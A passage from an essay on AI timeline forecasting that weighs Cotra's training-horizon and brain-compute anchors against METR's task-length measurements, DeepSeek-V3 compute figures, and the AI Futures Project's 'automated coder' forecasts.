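He also argues that short horizons are ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and are not yet transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizons, which concern feedback during training, with METR's measure of how long a task a trained model can do. Companies initially train language models mostly to predict the next token, which has a very short horizon, and the resulting models can now do tasks that take people many hours. That is evidence for her short-horizon anchor. A better test of it may come soon. If algorithms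 have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, 100 days of training on Colossus 2 would be equivalent to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, not far below her median of 10^31.

Yudkowsky's argument that brain comparisons are irrelevant is better supported now than when he made it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so writing 50 tokens per second takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below even the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. But training it took more computation than a brain performs in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person would need about 5,000 lifetimes to read its training text.

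A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, suggested why an AI might need a smaller network than the brain. An animal would need a longer life or faster neurons to get more experience, so larger brains may have evolved to compensate. AI companies can add text far more easily, so they can use a smaller network. If that is right, the brain's operations per second are high partly because animals are short of experience, a limit AI companies don't share. But DeepSeek-V3 can't do everything a person can, and a program that could might need to be much larger.

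Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that after more than a hundred hours of building small tools for his own work, he found it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of language models. He attributed this to fundamental abilities that they lack. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his experience illustrates how a system can use more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime and still not learn on the job as a person does.

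Forecasters have largely stopped relying on comparisons with the brain. The current model from the AI Futures Project, updated in August 2026, starts from METR's measurements. It estimates how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would produce an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

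This replaces the brain estimate with a threshold closer to what the forecasters want to predict, and they can check each new model against the trend. But they still have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to do before it can replace programmers. Alexander reports that the team guessed AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. He warns that METR's scale may not translate exactly into real work.
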